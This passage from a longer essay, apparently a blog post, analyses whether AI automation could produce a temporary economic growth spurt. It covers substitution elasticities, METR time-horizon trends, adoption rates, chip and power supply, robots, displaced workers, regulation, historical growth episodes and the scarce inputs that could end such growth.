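An earlier version of the essay may have contained a much larger number. Thinking A.I.des' *The Compounding Fail*, a blog post written with help from chatbots, says Jones put the gain from automating cognitive labor at roughly 50% over a decade. The formula gives that figure for a third of the economy at an elasticity of 0.5. If this secondhand account is right, Jones's estimate fell by more than half within months, and a different elasticity alone could explain the drop.

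### Automating all remote work

Epoch AI reaches a much higher estimate for almost the same event. It concludes in a newsletter essay that US GDP would at least double, and would probably grow more than tenfold, if AI automated all remote work, meaning work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection.

The essay used the AI model GPT-4o to label whether each job task in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, could be done remotely, and its author checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of tasks could be done remotely, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three in 18%. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that 37% of US jobs, which account for 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. If labor receives two-thirds of GDP, those wages are about 31% of GDP, close to the third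 that Jones and Tonetti assume for cognitive work.

So the two estimates hardly differ on the share automated. Epoch AI's lower estimate uses an elasticity of 0.5 and assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other tasks. If a fraction r of the freed inputs moves, and those inputs work as well as the ones already there, the gain is

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) × (1 + r·s/f)

This formula equals Jones and Tonetti's when r is 0 and Erdil and Besiroglu's when r is 1. With r at one-half and s at 34%, it gives a factor of 1.9, which is close to the doubling in the essay. A doubling over ten years adds slightly more than 7% a year.

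The higher estimate uses an elasticity of 10, which removes the bottleneck. Epoch AI illustrates the difference with two industries. As farming became more productive, it shrank from a large part of the economy to 1% or 2% of US GDP. When British textile makers adopted powered looms and spinning machines, their industry grew in importance. Remote work's share of the economy would shrink as farming's did if the elasticity is below 1, and grow as that of textiles did if it is above 1.

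The main evidence for a high elasticity comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home, but GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Many people also left the labor force in those months, which could explain most of the fall. Fitting the formula to these data gives an elasticity of 12.9, which the essay says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

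The pandemic doesn't show how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another. An accountant working from home does the same task in a different place. Nurses, farm workers and warehouse staff mostly kept going to work, so the economy never had to replace their tasks with more remote work. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar explanation, that many office tasks could always have been done remotely, and replies that this would leave more work for AI to automate. That is a fair reply about the share of tasks automated, but accepting the explanation removes the pandemic's support for a high elasticity of substitution between tasks.

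The essay also uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labor as a stand-in. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most lie between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggests a value near 4. But many skilled workers, such as surgeons, have to work in person. These estimates may also have the same flaw as those for capital and labor, because firms can move a task from one group of workers to another when the first becomes expensive.

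For the low end, the author uses a σ of 0.5, a common value for substitution between food and other goods, and calls it pessimistic because food is hard to replace. However, several of the estimates for capital and labor are no higher, and those are upper bounds on substitution between tasks. Epoch AI's own GATE model uses about 0.6 between tasks. If σ were 0.3 and the other assumptions stayed the same, automating remote work would raise output by about 50%, or 4.2% a year over a decade. The formula also leaves out capital, so even the doubling assumes the economy builds enough equipment and buildings for everyone who moves into physical work.

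Epoch AI's doubling is therefore a reasonable middle estimate if investment keeps up. The tenfold gain depends on an elasticity for which the evidence is weak.

### AI that is plentiful but not free

No AI system can supply unlimited work. If AI supplies m times as much of each automated task as people did, and nobody changes jobs, output rises by a factor of

(f + s·m^ρ)^(1/ρ)

How close a finite amount comes to the limit depends strongly on the elasticity, as the case of cognitive work shows.

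| Amount of cognitive work relative to before | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| 10 times | 1.19 | 1.43 | 1.80 |
| 100 times | 1.19 | 1.49 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 times | 1.19 | 1.50 | 2.92 |
| Unlimited | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |

At an elasticity of 0.3, the economy gets nearly the whole gain from a tenfold increase in cognitive work, and further computing power for the same tasks adds almost nothing. At 0.75, a tenfold increase brings only about a third of the possible gain, and even a thousandfold increase leaves a fifth of it unrealized. Assuming unlimited AI therefore has little effect on Jones and Tonetti's low estimates but inflates the high ones. Merely doubling cognitive work gives a gain of between 14% and 24% at all three elasticities, so it might not be possible to tell from early data on AI's effect on output which one is right.

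Computing power matters most for Epoch AI's higher estimate. The essay assumes 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers as today. If 34% of the US labor force counts as remote, that means about 6 billion to 56 billion digital workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million. At an elasticity of 0.5, most of the added workers would contribute little to output. Ten times as many remote workers, or about 560 million, would raise output to 1.8 times its old level, and going from 100 to 1,000 times as many would add less than 1%. At an elasticity of 10, the same step would raise the gain from about 30 times to about 300 times. The tenfold growth that Epoch AI considers probable is smaller than either of these gains, but it would still require billions of digital workers and the high elasticity.

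## How quickly the gain could arrive

Growth during a spurt depends on how fast the gain spreads through the economy, not on how long it takes to start. If every firm spent ten years preparing for AI and then switched within the same three years, the spurt would come later, but growth would be just as fast as without the wait. If firms switched one after another over fifty years, each might improve suddenly without any spurt in national growth.

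New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Let T be the number of years in which adoption rises from 10% to 90%, and let the full gain multiply output by a factor G. If the curve is logistic, the standard form of an S-curve, and each percentage point of adoption raises output by the same proportion, annual growth from the technology peaks at G^(1.1/T) − 1, on top of ordinary growth.

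| Full gain | T = 5 years | T = 10 years | T = 20 years | T = 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16.5% a year | 7.9% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Fourfold | 35.7% | 16.5% | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| Tenfold | 66.0% | 28.8% | 13.5% | 5.2% |

T depends on the slowest of several processes. AI has to become able to do the work, firms have to reorganize around it, and someone has to build the chips, power stations and robots. The law also has to allow firms to replace workers, and those workers then have to find other jobs.

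### AI time horizons

METR tracks AI capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in less than two years.

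The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, a bias that remains untested.

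Some tenfold increases in time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian fitted a more flexible curve than METR's to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, so the recent doublings probably reflect more progress than some of the early ones did.

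Tasks with checkable answers may not represent paid work. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, but no model fully met the standard on any task. Work of that quality saves an expert some time but does not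 replace them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. At a success rate of 80%, the trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available in September 2026, the trend implies a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate for real work is about 12 minutes. Naam converts a separate index of benchmark scores into the trend's figures, which may account for part of the gap.

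If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would delay a spurt by about a year and a half without flattening it. More importantly, Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but if AI keeps improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the gain will spread over more years.

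### Whether automation comes suddenly or evenly

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways AI might take over work. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at some group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at almost everything.

They tested this on more than 6,000 tasks from the O*NET database. All had a substantial written part and were chosen because AI could save at least 10% of the time they take. They turned the tasks into about 12,000 concrete examples and gave each example to several of 41 language models. People with experience of the job then judged how a manager would rate each answer. Across all the models, 60% of the answers were usable without editing, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

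Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. Starting from a 60% success rate, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered the rate by about 7 percentage points. In METR's earlier data, which Mertens and colleagues reanalyzed for comparison, the same increase would lower it by about 26 points. They say the results differ because METR's tasks mostly have one right answer, while office work is more varied and less exact. So the crashing wave may occur in software but not elsewhere.

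The success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to above 70% in the summer of 2025. If this continues, the best models will do most of the tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow.

In the same data, the length of the longest task that AI can do half the time doubles every 2.7 months. That is even faster than METR's estimate, although success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When success hardly depends on task length, a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length of the longest task AI can do half the time. A short doubling time is therefore compatible with slow automation. On the logistic curve that Mertens and colleagues fit, the success rate on a given task takes about 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If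 output followed success rates exactly, growth from a fourfold gain would peak at about 13% a year.

Their examples leave out much of what makes office work slow, such as finding a missing file or waiting days for a colleague to reply. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and answers could be no longer than 700 words.

### Gains that come late

Output need not follow success rates on single tasks, because most work consists of several tasks in sequence. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must be right, and nobody corrects mistakes along the way. If AI gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 3% of jobs. At 88% per step it completes 28%, and at 97% it completes 74%. The range that Mertens and colleagues project for 2030 therefore runs from an AI that is rarely useful on its own to one that usually is. Having ten steps instead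 of one shortens the rise in success only modestly. At the pace they measured, going from 10% to 90% success would take about nine years for the ten-step job, compared with 12 years for a single step.

In a note in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), Trammell gives a stronger reason to expect gains to arrive late. In the example, a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it, and AI takes over the writing. But people debug their own code faster than someone else's, because they learned how it works while writing it. If the programmer is three-quarters as productive at debugging the AI's code, debugging takes two-thirds of the day, so AI saves one-third of the day instead of half. If the programmer is half as productive, debugging takes the whole day and AI saves nothing. Once AI can also debug, it frees the whole day at once.

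*Workflows and Automation*, Trammell's working paper on the idea, defines a workflow as a cluster of tasks linked in this way. Automating the first few tasks in a workflow has little or no effect on output, because people still do some of them by hand to stay good at the remaining tasks. Automating those remaining tasks raises output more. The effect grows further at a larger scale if machines also learn by doing, because a machine can apply experience from one job to many others.

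Evidence from workplaces fits part of this. Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that a step is more likely to go to AI if AI already does the steps next to it, as one would expect if handing work between people and machines takes extra time and effort.

Trammell's argument explains how AI could be very capable yet barely raise productivity, and why that could change abruptly. But it applies to one workflow at a time, and a spurt in national output requires many workflows to reach the last step within a few years of each other. This is more likely with AI than with earlier machines, because the same missing ability, such as noticing one's own mistakes, may be holding up thousands of workflows.

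### Adoption and the productivity J-curve

Official surveys show that business use of AI is growing fast from a low base. The US Census Bureau found that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in the autumn of 2023 to about 10% two years later. After the bureau widened its question to cover any business function, the figure was about 18% at the end of 2025. In the European Union, Eurostat found that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before.

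If both series continued along logistic curves at these rates, adoption would take eight or nine years to go from 10% to 90%. That is close to the ten-year column in the table above, and quick by historical standards. But these surveys count a firm that asks a chatbot to draft advertisements the same as one that has automated its accounts, so serious use must lag behind the reported adoption rate.

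Serious use of AI can spread very quickly inside a firm that wants it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes how Codex, its coding agent, spread within the company. Until August 2025, Codex made up less than a tenth of the average employee's AI use, measured in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. By 2026 it was the main AI tool in every department, including legal and recruiting. Adoption may be slower at other firms, since few of them employ the people who built the tool.

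Elsewhere, reorganization usually takes longer, and productivity can fall before it rises. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten off production for three years to redesign its work around AI. Output falls by about 10%. The redesign is an investment, but national statistics mostly don't count it as one, so measured productivity falls too. Once the new system works and the ten people return, measured productivity jumps. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Because the statistics understate productivity in a technology's early years and overstate it later, a spurt could look steeper than it really was.

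Electrification is the usual example. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Factories ran on a single steam engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to each machine by belts. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and put the factory in a cheaper single-story building. Productivity in US manufacturing then grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s, and the economic historian Paul David traced roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors.

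This history shows a delay of about forty years followed by a gain that arrived within roughly ten, though people often cite it to show that AI will raise growth slowly. The delay for AI should be shorter, since most firms already have the computers and internet connections they need and don't have to put up new buildings. But redesigning the work may take as long as ever. AT&T, the American telephone company, began replacing its operators with automatic switches in the late 1910s, using a technology from the 1880s, and needed decades to finish because nearly every other part of the business depended on how it connected calls.

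### Chips and electricity

Erdil and Besiroglu's limit of 100 million simulated workers dates from 2023, but it can be updated using their assumptions. They count an H100, the leading AI chip of that year, as about four times as fast as a brain and assume it runs at 40% of capacity. One H100 therefore does the work of about 1.6 brains.

By January 2026, AI chips with the combined power of more than 15 million H100s had reached customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At 1.6 brains per H100, they could run 24 million simulated people at once. Because chips can run 168 hours a week and people work about 40, that equals about 100 million full-time workers. This matches Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 figure only by coincidence, since they counted all computing hardware, not just AI chips.

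Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will reach the equivalent of about 100 million H100s at the end of 2027. By the same arithmetic, these could run 160 million simulated people at once, or do the work of nearly 700 million full-time workers.

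Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reaches a similar number from the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need and the amount a working agent takes up, rather than by comparing chips with brains. It reports that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they are based on the best models, or billions if they are based on efficient open models. It also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, so a task that only the most expensive models can do today could become cheap within a year or two.

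However, an AI agent can't do everything a human worker does. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) concluded that OpenAI alone had enough hardware to run tens of millions of digital workers, but only for a narrow set of tasks.

If AI could do remote work as well as people, 700 million digital workers would be about 12 times the number of Americans who do such work, which is roughly 56 million. At an elasticity of 0.5, that would give the United States most of the gain available from unlimited cognitive work. The world, with more than three billion workers, would need several more years of growth in chip production. AI companies would also keep many of the chips for their own research.

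Power may slow the expansion before chips do. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) puts the existing hardware's electricity demand at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's. At the same efficiency, 100 million H100 equivalents would need almost 70 gigawatts, or about a seventh of average US electricity consumption. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the actual demand would be lower, but meeting it would still require building many power plants and grid connections in two years. Hardware therefore does not rule out a gain within five years for cognitive work.

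### Robots

Unless tasks substitute for each other fairly easily, a large spurt requires AI to take over some physical work, and the machines for that hardly exist. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year, but most of them repeat a few fixed movements.

About 110 million Americans have jobs they could not do from home. To build one robot for each of them, manufacturers would have to double their annual production every year for almost seven years, even if no other country bought any. Fewer robots might be enough, because some of these jobs need no robot and a robot that works day and night could replace more than one person. But robots would first have to become much more capable.

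Doubling production every year is possible. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. They had a government that would buy every aircraft and could order car makers to stop making cars.

Some physical processes take a fixed amount of time however many machines are available. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* notes that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development, so AI's contribution is unlikely to reach patients by then under current rules. It forecasts that physical research will advance proportionally less than digital research for the rest of the decade. A spurt that began before 2030 would therefore have to come mainly from office work and the improvements it makes possible elsewhere.

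### How long displaced workers take to move

GATE assumes that displaced workers change tasks either instantly or never, but real workers fall somewhere in between. In a US government survey in January 2024, about two-thirds of people who had lost long-held jobs in the previous three years were working again. Many displaced workers earn less for a long time. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1980s, and found that they still earned about 25% less than expected around six years later.

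Suppose cognitive work made up a third of the economy and becomes free, and the elasticity is 0.5. Output rises to 1.5 times its old level if no cognitive workers move to other work, and to 2.25 times if they all do. If, as after ordinary layoffs, two-thirds move and are three-quarters as productive as the people already doing that work, the formula for partial reallocation gives about 1.9 times. So even this slow adjustment would deliver about half of the extra gain from reallocation within a few years.

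But ordinary layoffs are much smaller than the displacement AI might cause. The survey covered 2.6 million people over three years, while about 56 million Americans do remote work. When many people in one place lose the same kind of work, recovery takes far longer. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American regions whose factories lost out to Chinese imports after 2000 were still suffering more than a decade later. Office workers live near a wider range of employers than those factory workers did, but most of the remaining jobs would be physical, and a 50-year-old accountant can't become an electrician in a few months. If AI displaced people at that scale within five years, their moves to other jobs would probably contribute little to growth for another five.

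### Licensing and liability

Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways governments could slow AI down. They could restrict or tax very large training runs, forbid AI to do certain work without human supervision, or interpret copyright so strictly that developers lack data. Erdil and Besiroglu think these measures are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect rules on AI to work less like the rules on nuclear energy and more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, because countries that declined to restrict AI would gain so much economically and militarily.

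Their historical example is Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machines during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The example shows that one country could not keep a technology from others, but it is weaker evidence about rules within a country, such as those on who may practice medicine or law. Those rules have lasted for generations because the professions that benefit from them also help to enforce them.

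About a fifth of American workers hold an occupational license, and states have begun to decide whether AI may do licensed work. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, although licensed therapists may still use it for paperwork. In January 2026, Utah started a trial in which an AI system renews routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Because fifty states are deciding separately, the rules will probably loosen over many years, which would produce slow growth rather than a spurt.

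Liability can keep people in a task even where no license is required. If a hospital could be sued for an AI system's mistake, it may want a doctor to check every result. If checking takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, each doctor can handle at most ten times as many cases, however fast the AI becomes. If checking takes half the time, each doctor can handle at most twice as many. A supervision rule therefore harms growth much less than a ban, provided the check is quick. It may not be, because checking work that one did not do can take nearly as long as doing it, as in Trammell's example of debugging.

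### Earlier growth spurts

Economies have grown very fast for limited periods before, but never for the reason that AI would make them do so.

| Episode | Pace | Main cause | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1955–73 | Output grew about 9% a year | Investment, workers leaving farms, foreign technology | Japan caught up with richer countries, and oil prices soared |
| United States, 1940–44 | Output grew about 15% a year | War orders, and unemployed people and idle factories to meet them | The war ended |
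| United States, 1995–2004 | Output per hour grew about 3% a year, twice the earlier rate | Making and using computers | Firms had made the main improvements |

Japan's output grew almost fivefold in 18 years, and South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and later China had similar booms. These cases show that firms can build factories, cities and power stations fast enough for growth of around 10% a year, and that millions of people can change occupation within a generation. They are weaker evidence about an economy that has no more advanced country to learn from. Japan could buy machines that other countries had spent decades perfecting, whereas an economy transformed by AI would have to work out for itself how to use AI.

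The comparison does favor a spurt in one respect, though, because investment could keep adding digital workers. Alwyn Young found that growth in the smaller East Asian economies between 1966 and 1990 came mostly from more workers, more schooling and more equipment. Total factor productivity grew by only 1.7% a year in South Korea and 0.2% in Singapore. Growth from adding inputs slowed when families had no more people to send to work and most children already finished school.

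The American war economy is the only one of the three cases in which a country at the frontier grew at anything like the rates AI researchers discuss. Output rose by more than three-quarters in four years. But in 1940 about one worker in seven was unemployed by the official count, and many factories stood partly idle, so the country could produce much more without new ways of working. Alexander Field has found that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, as firms rushed to make unfamiliar products. The government also fixed prices and bought a large part of the output, which makes the growth figures less meaningful than usual. The war does show how quickly a rich country can turn its factories to a new purpose when it puts speed ahead of cost.

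The computer boom of 1995 to 2004 was far smaller than the other two, but it more closely resembles a spurt from AI. Computers, a general-purpose technology, raised productivity growth in the richest large economy decades after firms first bought them, and then the growth rate fell back. John Fernald found that the slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008 and was strongest in the industries that made computers or used them heavily. A level effect produces this pattern. Retailers, for example, reorganized their warehouses and deliveries around computers, but they could gain from that change only once.

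Over those nine years, the boom raised output per hour about 14% above its earlier trend. To double output in the same time, AI would have to add about 8 percentage points to annual growth, more than five times what computers added at their peak.

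## What would bring a spurt to an end

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks lasting growth of 30% a year is very unlikely. But he told Davidson, in an exchange about Davidson's 2021 report, that a limited period of such growth, "like a decade", was more plausible. The Foundation for American Innovation expects a temporary speed-up, and argues that the faster growth becomes, the sooner the economy will reach its new level and slow down. Growth could slow because some tasks might always need people, because land or materials might run short, or because experiments and construction take time. These obstacles would take effect at very different sizes of economy.

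### Three long-run paths

Jones and Tonetti consider what happens if machines go on improving forever. The outcome depends on the hardest tasks.

Suppose machines can never do 5% of tasks. Once they do the other 95% in unlimited amounts, output will have risen 3.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, or 20-fold if it is 0.5, even if nobody changes jobs. After that, income per person grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5%, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

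Growth would therefore end up well below today's rate. At 0.5% a year, income takes 139 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2%. In this model, most of today's growth comes from machines taking over new tasks. A spurt would use up those gains in a few years, when they might otherwise have been spread over generations.

If machines can do every task, however badly, growth explodes. Wages rise as the economy grows, until even a poor machine costs less than a person at the last task people still do. Output then depends entirely on machines, and people can build more of them through investment and improve them through research.

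Between these cases is one in which machines get steadily worse towards the hard end of the range but are useless only at the very last task. The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti have found examples of this case in which growth explodes and others in which it doesn't. With their numbers for the computer industry, it explodes. With those for private business, it climbs very slowly towards 19% a year. That figure comes from the formula

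long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

with Φ, their measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself, at 0.95 and population growth at 1% a year. If the population stopped growing, the same formula would give zero.

A spurt could also fade even if every task is eventually automated. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate a burst of automation followed by slow progress through a long tail of harder tasks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do everything people can.) Wages collapse at first because AI displaces workers faster than firms can build the machines that would make the remaining human work valuable. After about nine years, firms have built enough machines, and wages start to grow again along with output, at the slower pace that the harder tasks allow.

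Past data can't show which of the three paths the economy is on. Jones and Tonetti could fit all three to the same data from 1950 to 2023 because the paths differ only in tasks that machines don't yet do.

### Which tasks might stay human

Jones and Tonetti say people will probably still do some kinds of work for decades, such as comforting a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sports. The reasons vary, since rewiring is hard for a machine while sports fans want to watch people.

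*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines how the difficulty of automating tasks affects whether human work lasts. Its title refers to Hans Moravec's observation that much of what people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, is hard for machines. If computing power stays limited, human work can survive because some tasks cost too much to automate. If computing power grows without limit, human work is sure to last only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost. Few jobs are impossible to automate, and rewiring a building surely isn't one of them. High cost alone might not protect a job for long, since wages for the remaining work would rise until an expensive machine was worth buying.

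Those high wages would also attract inventors. Suppose that 95% of tasks have become free and the elasticity is 0.5. Almost all spending then goes to the last 5%. Automating a tenth of those, or 0.5% of all tasks, would raise output by 11%, compared with 0.5% for automating the same share of tasks today. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at all the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list that are necessary for growth. That date is bold, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

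Incentives matter much less where customers are paying for a human to do the work. Computers play better chess than any human, yet people still follow human tournaments. Market Designer, the economist Alvin Roth's blog, quotes a survey of Americans' views on automating 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of them with current AI and 58% if AI did the work better and more cheaply. They still opposed automating another 12%, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, on moral grounds. Harvard's D3, a research institute, reports that resistance faded most readily for jobs such as clerk and data entry keyer.

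If those off-limits occupations made up 12% of the economy's costs and were never automated, output could rise 2.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 8.3-fold at 0.5, before anyone changed jobs. But the survey counted occupations, not wages, and people don't always spend according to their stated principles.

Erdil and Besiroglu think people would insist on human work for only 5% to 10% of tasks. Even if the share were 25%, with an elasticity of one-third, they calculate an eightfold gain, and they conclude that such preferences are very unlikely to block explosive growth. The gain would be only twofold if displaced workers didn't move to the human-only jobs. Even an eightfold gain would be over after eight years of 30% growth, so these preferences would still allow a spurt but could also end it.

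Elsewhere in the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu use the same 25% and the same elasticity for a world in which AI is too unreliable to work without supervision. They say explosive growth could plausibly fail to happen in that world. Whether an eightfold gain counts as explosive depends on how many years it takes, which they don't settle in either passage.

Laws could also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society keeps human after machines can do them, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. They doubt all of these jobs would last. Human judges would be hard to defend if AI judges were plainly fairer, and people might one day be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

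Holding back automation would also sacrifice more output over time. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI could do everything within 20 years, but a government slows automation to keep wages rising. The country gives up little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of what it could have produced. That loss would be a strong reason to repeal laws that limit automation. But people who were already 20 times richer might prefer keeping human judges to doubling their income again.

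Work that only humans do might limit measured output without limiting industry. Bayesian Investor allows that dementia care and sports may stay human, but points out that building more factories doesn't require either. Erdil and Besiroglu note that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if consumers' preferences held back gross world product.

### Land, energy and materials

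Korinek and Suh add an input that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, to the task-based model:

Y = A · N^α · M^(1−α)

Here N is the combined output of all tasks, M is the fixed amount of the scarce input, and 1 − α is that input's share of income. When machines can do any task, investment can keep raising N. But M stays the same, so each additional machine adds less than the one before. Eventually another machine earns only enough to cover its wear and persuade people to save. Growth then stops because investment only replaces worn-out machines.

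In Korinek and Suh's example, the scarce input receives 10% of income and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, labor is no longer scarcer than machines, and the capital stock slowly approaches its final size.

How much the economy grows before growth stops depends on the scarce input's share. Suppose machines can do every task and at first earn twice the minimum return investors need. Output can then rise 512-fold before the return falls to that minimum if the share is 10%, but only fivefold if the share is 30%.

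Growth stops in this model only because technology, A, stays constant. If AI also did the research, Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for accelerating growth would apply. A scarce input with a 10% share leaves β at 0.9. Adding their 0.32 for the returns to research gives 1.22, which is above 1, so growth would accelerate despite the scarcity. Korinek and Suh expect fixed inputs to limit both production and research eventually, but they don't model the two together.

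The formula also assumes that machines can partly make up for missing materials, for instance by recycling more or mining poorer ores. If substitution were harder, a scarce input would limit output in the same way as a task that machines can never do, though displaced workers can help with such a task and can't create more land. An input that makes up 10% of costs would cap the gain at 10 times if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and at 2.7 times if it were 0.3.

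A real shortage would therefore have to involve something essential that is hard to find and hard to replace. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of articles about how fast an automated economy could grow, suggests precious metals, and estimates that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Electronics makers use gold, but would use less as the price rose. Iron, aluminum and silicon, by contrast, are among the most common elements in the Earth's crust. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, a podcast interview, also concludes that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

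### A thousandfold in 25 years

One of Benjamin Jones's objections to lasting 30% growth is that, by his calculation, it would make people about 1,000 times richer in 25 years (the figure is actually about 700). Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation.

Such growth would require new inventions as well as more of what already exists. More self-driving cars, for example, would not get anyone across town faster, and might even cause more traffic. Inventing a faster way to travel would take experiments, and an AI system that needed a larger particle accelerator to test its theories would have to wait years for the result. New inventions also depend on other changes. Airplanes replaced horses only after people had built airports and trained pilots, and anything 1,000 times better than an airplane would need similar changes, which the owners and workers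 who stood to lose would resist.

Davidson replied that much of the growth could come from things that already exist. Some people consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world output is about $10,000 per person. Raising everyone's consumption to $1 million a year would require output to grow 100-fold, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth. AI could also provide expert medical advice, teaching and legal help without much new infrastructure.

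The point about expert services is persuasive, but rich people also spend money on large houses, private flights and land in desirable places. Providing these for eight billion people would take an enormous amount of construction, and the supply of desirable land, such as beachfront, is limited.

Benjamin Jones also objected that this growth would mostly be poor countries catching up. Many of them can't make full use of existing technology because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that poor countries are poor partly because they lack skilled workers, since skilled foreigners there often earn nearly as much as they would at home. Even if poor countries caught up completely, the boom would be temporary, because raising the whole world to the average American income would multiply output about sixfold,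 which takes seven years at 30% growth.

They also disagreed about bottlenecks. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, Benjamin Jones calculated that income would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would rise fourfold. Without reallocation, those answers imply elasticities of substitution between tasks of about 0.37 and 0.67. Davidson accepted that bottlenecks would slow growth after the fourfold rise, unless AI began providing something else people valued, such as much longer lives.

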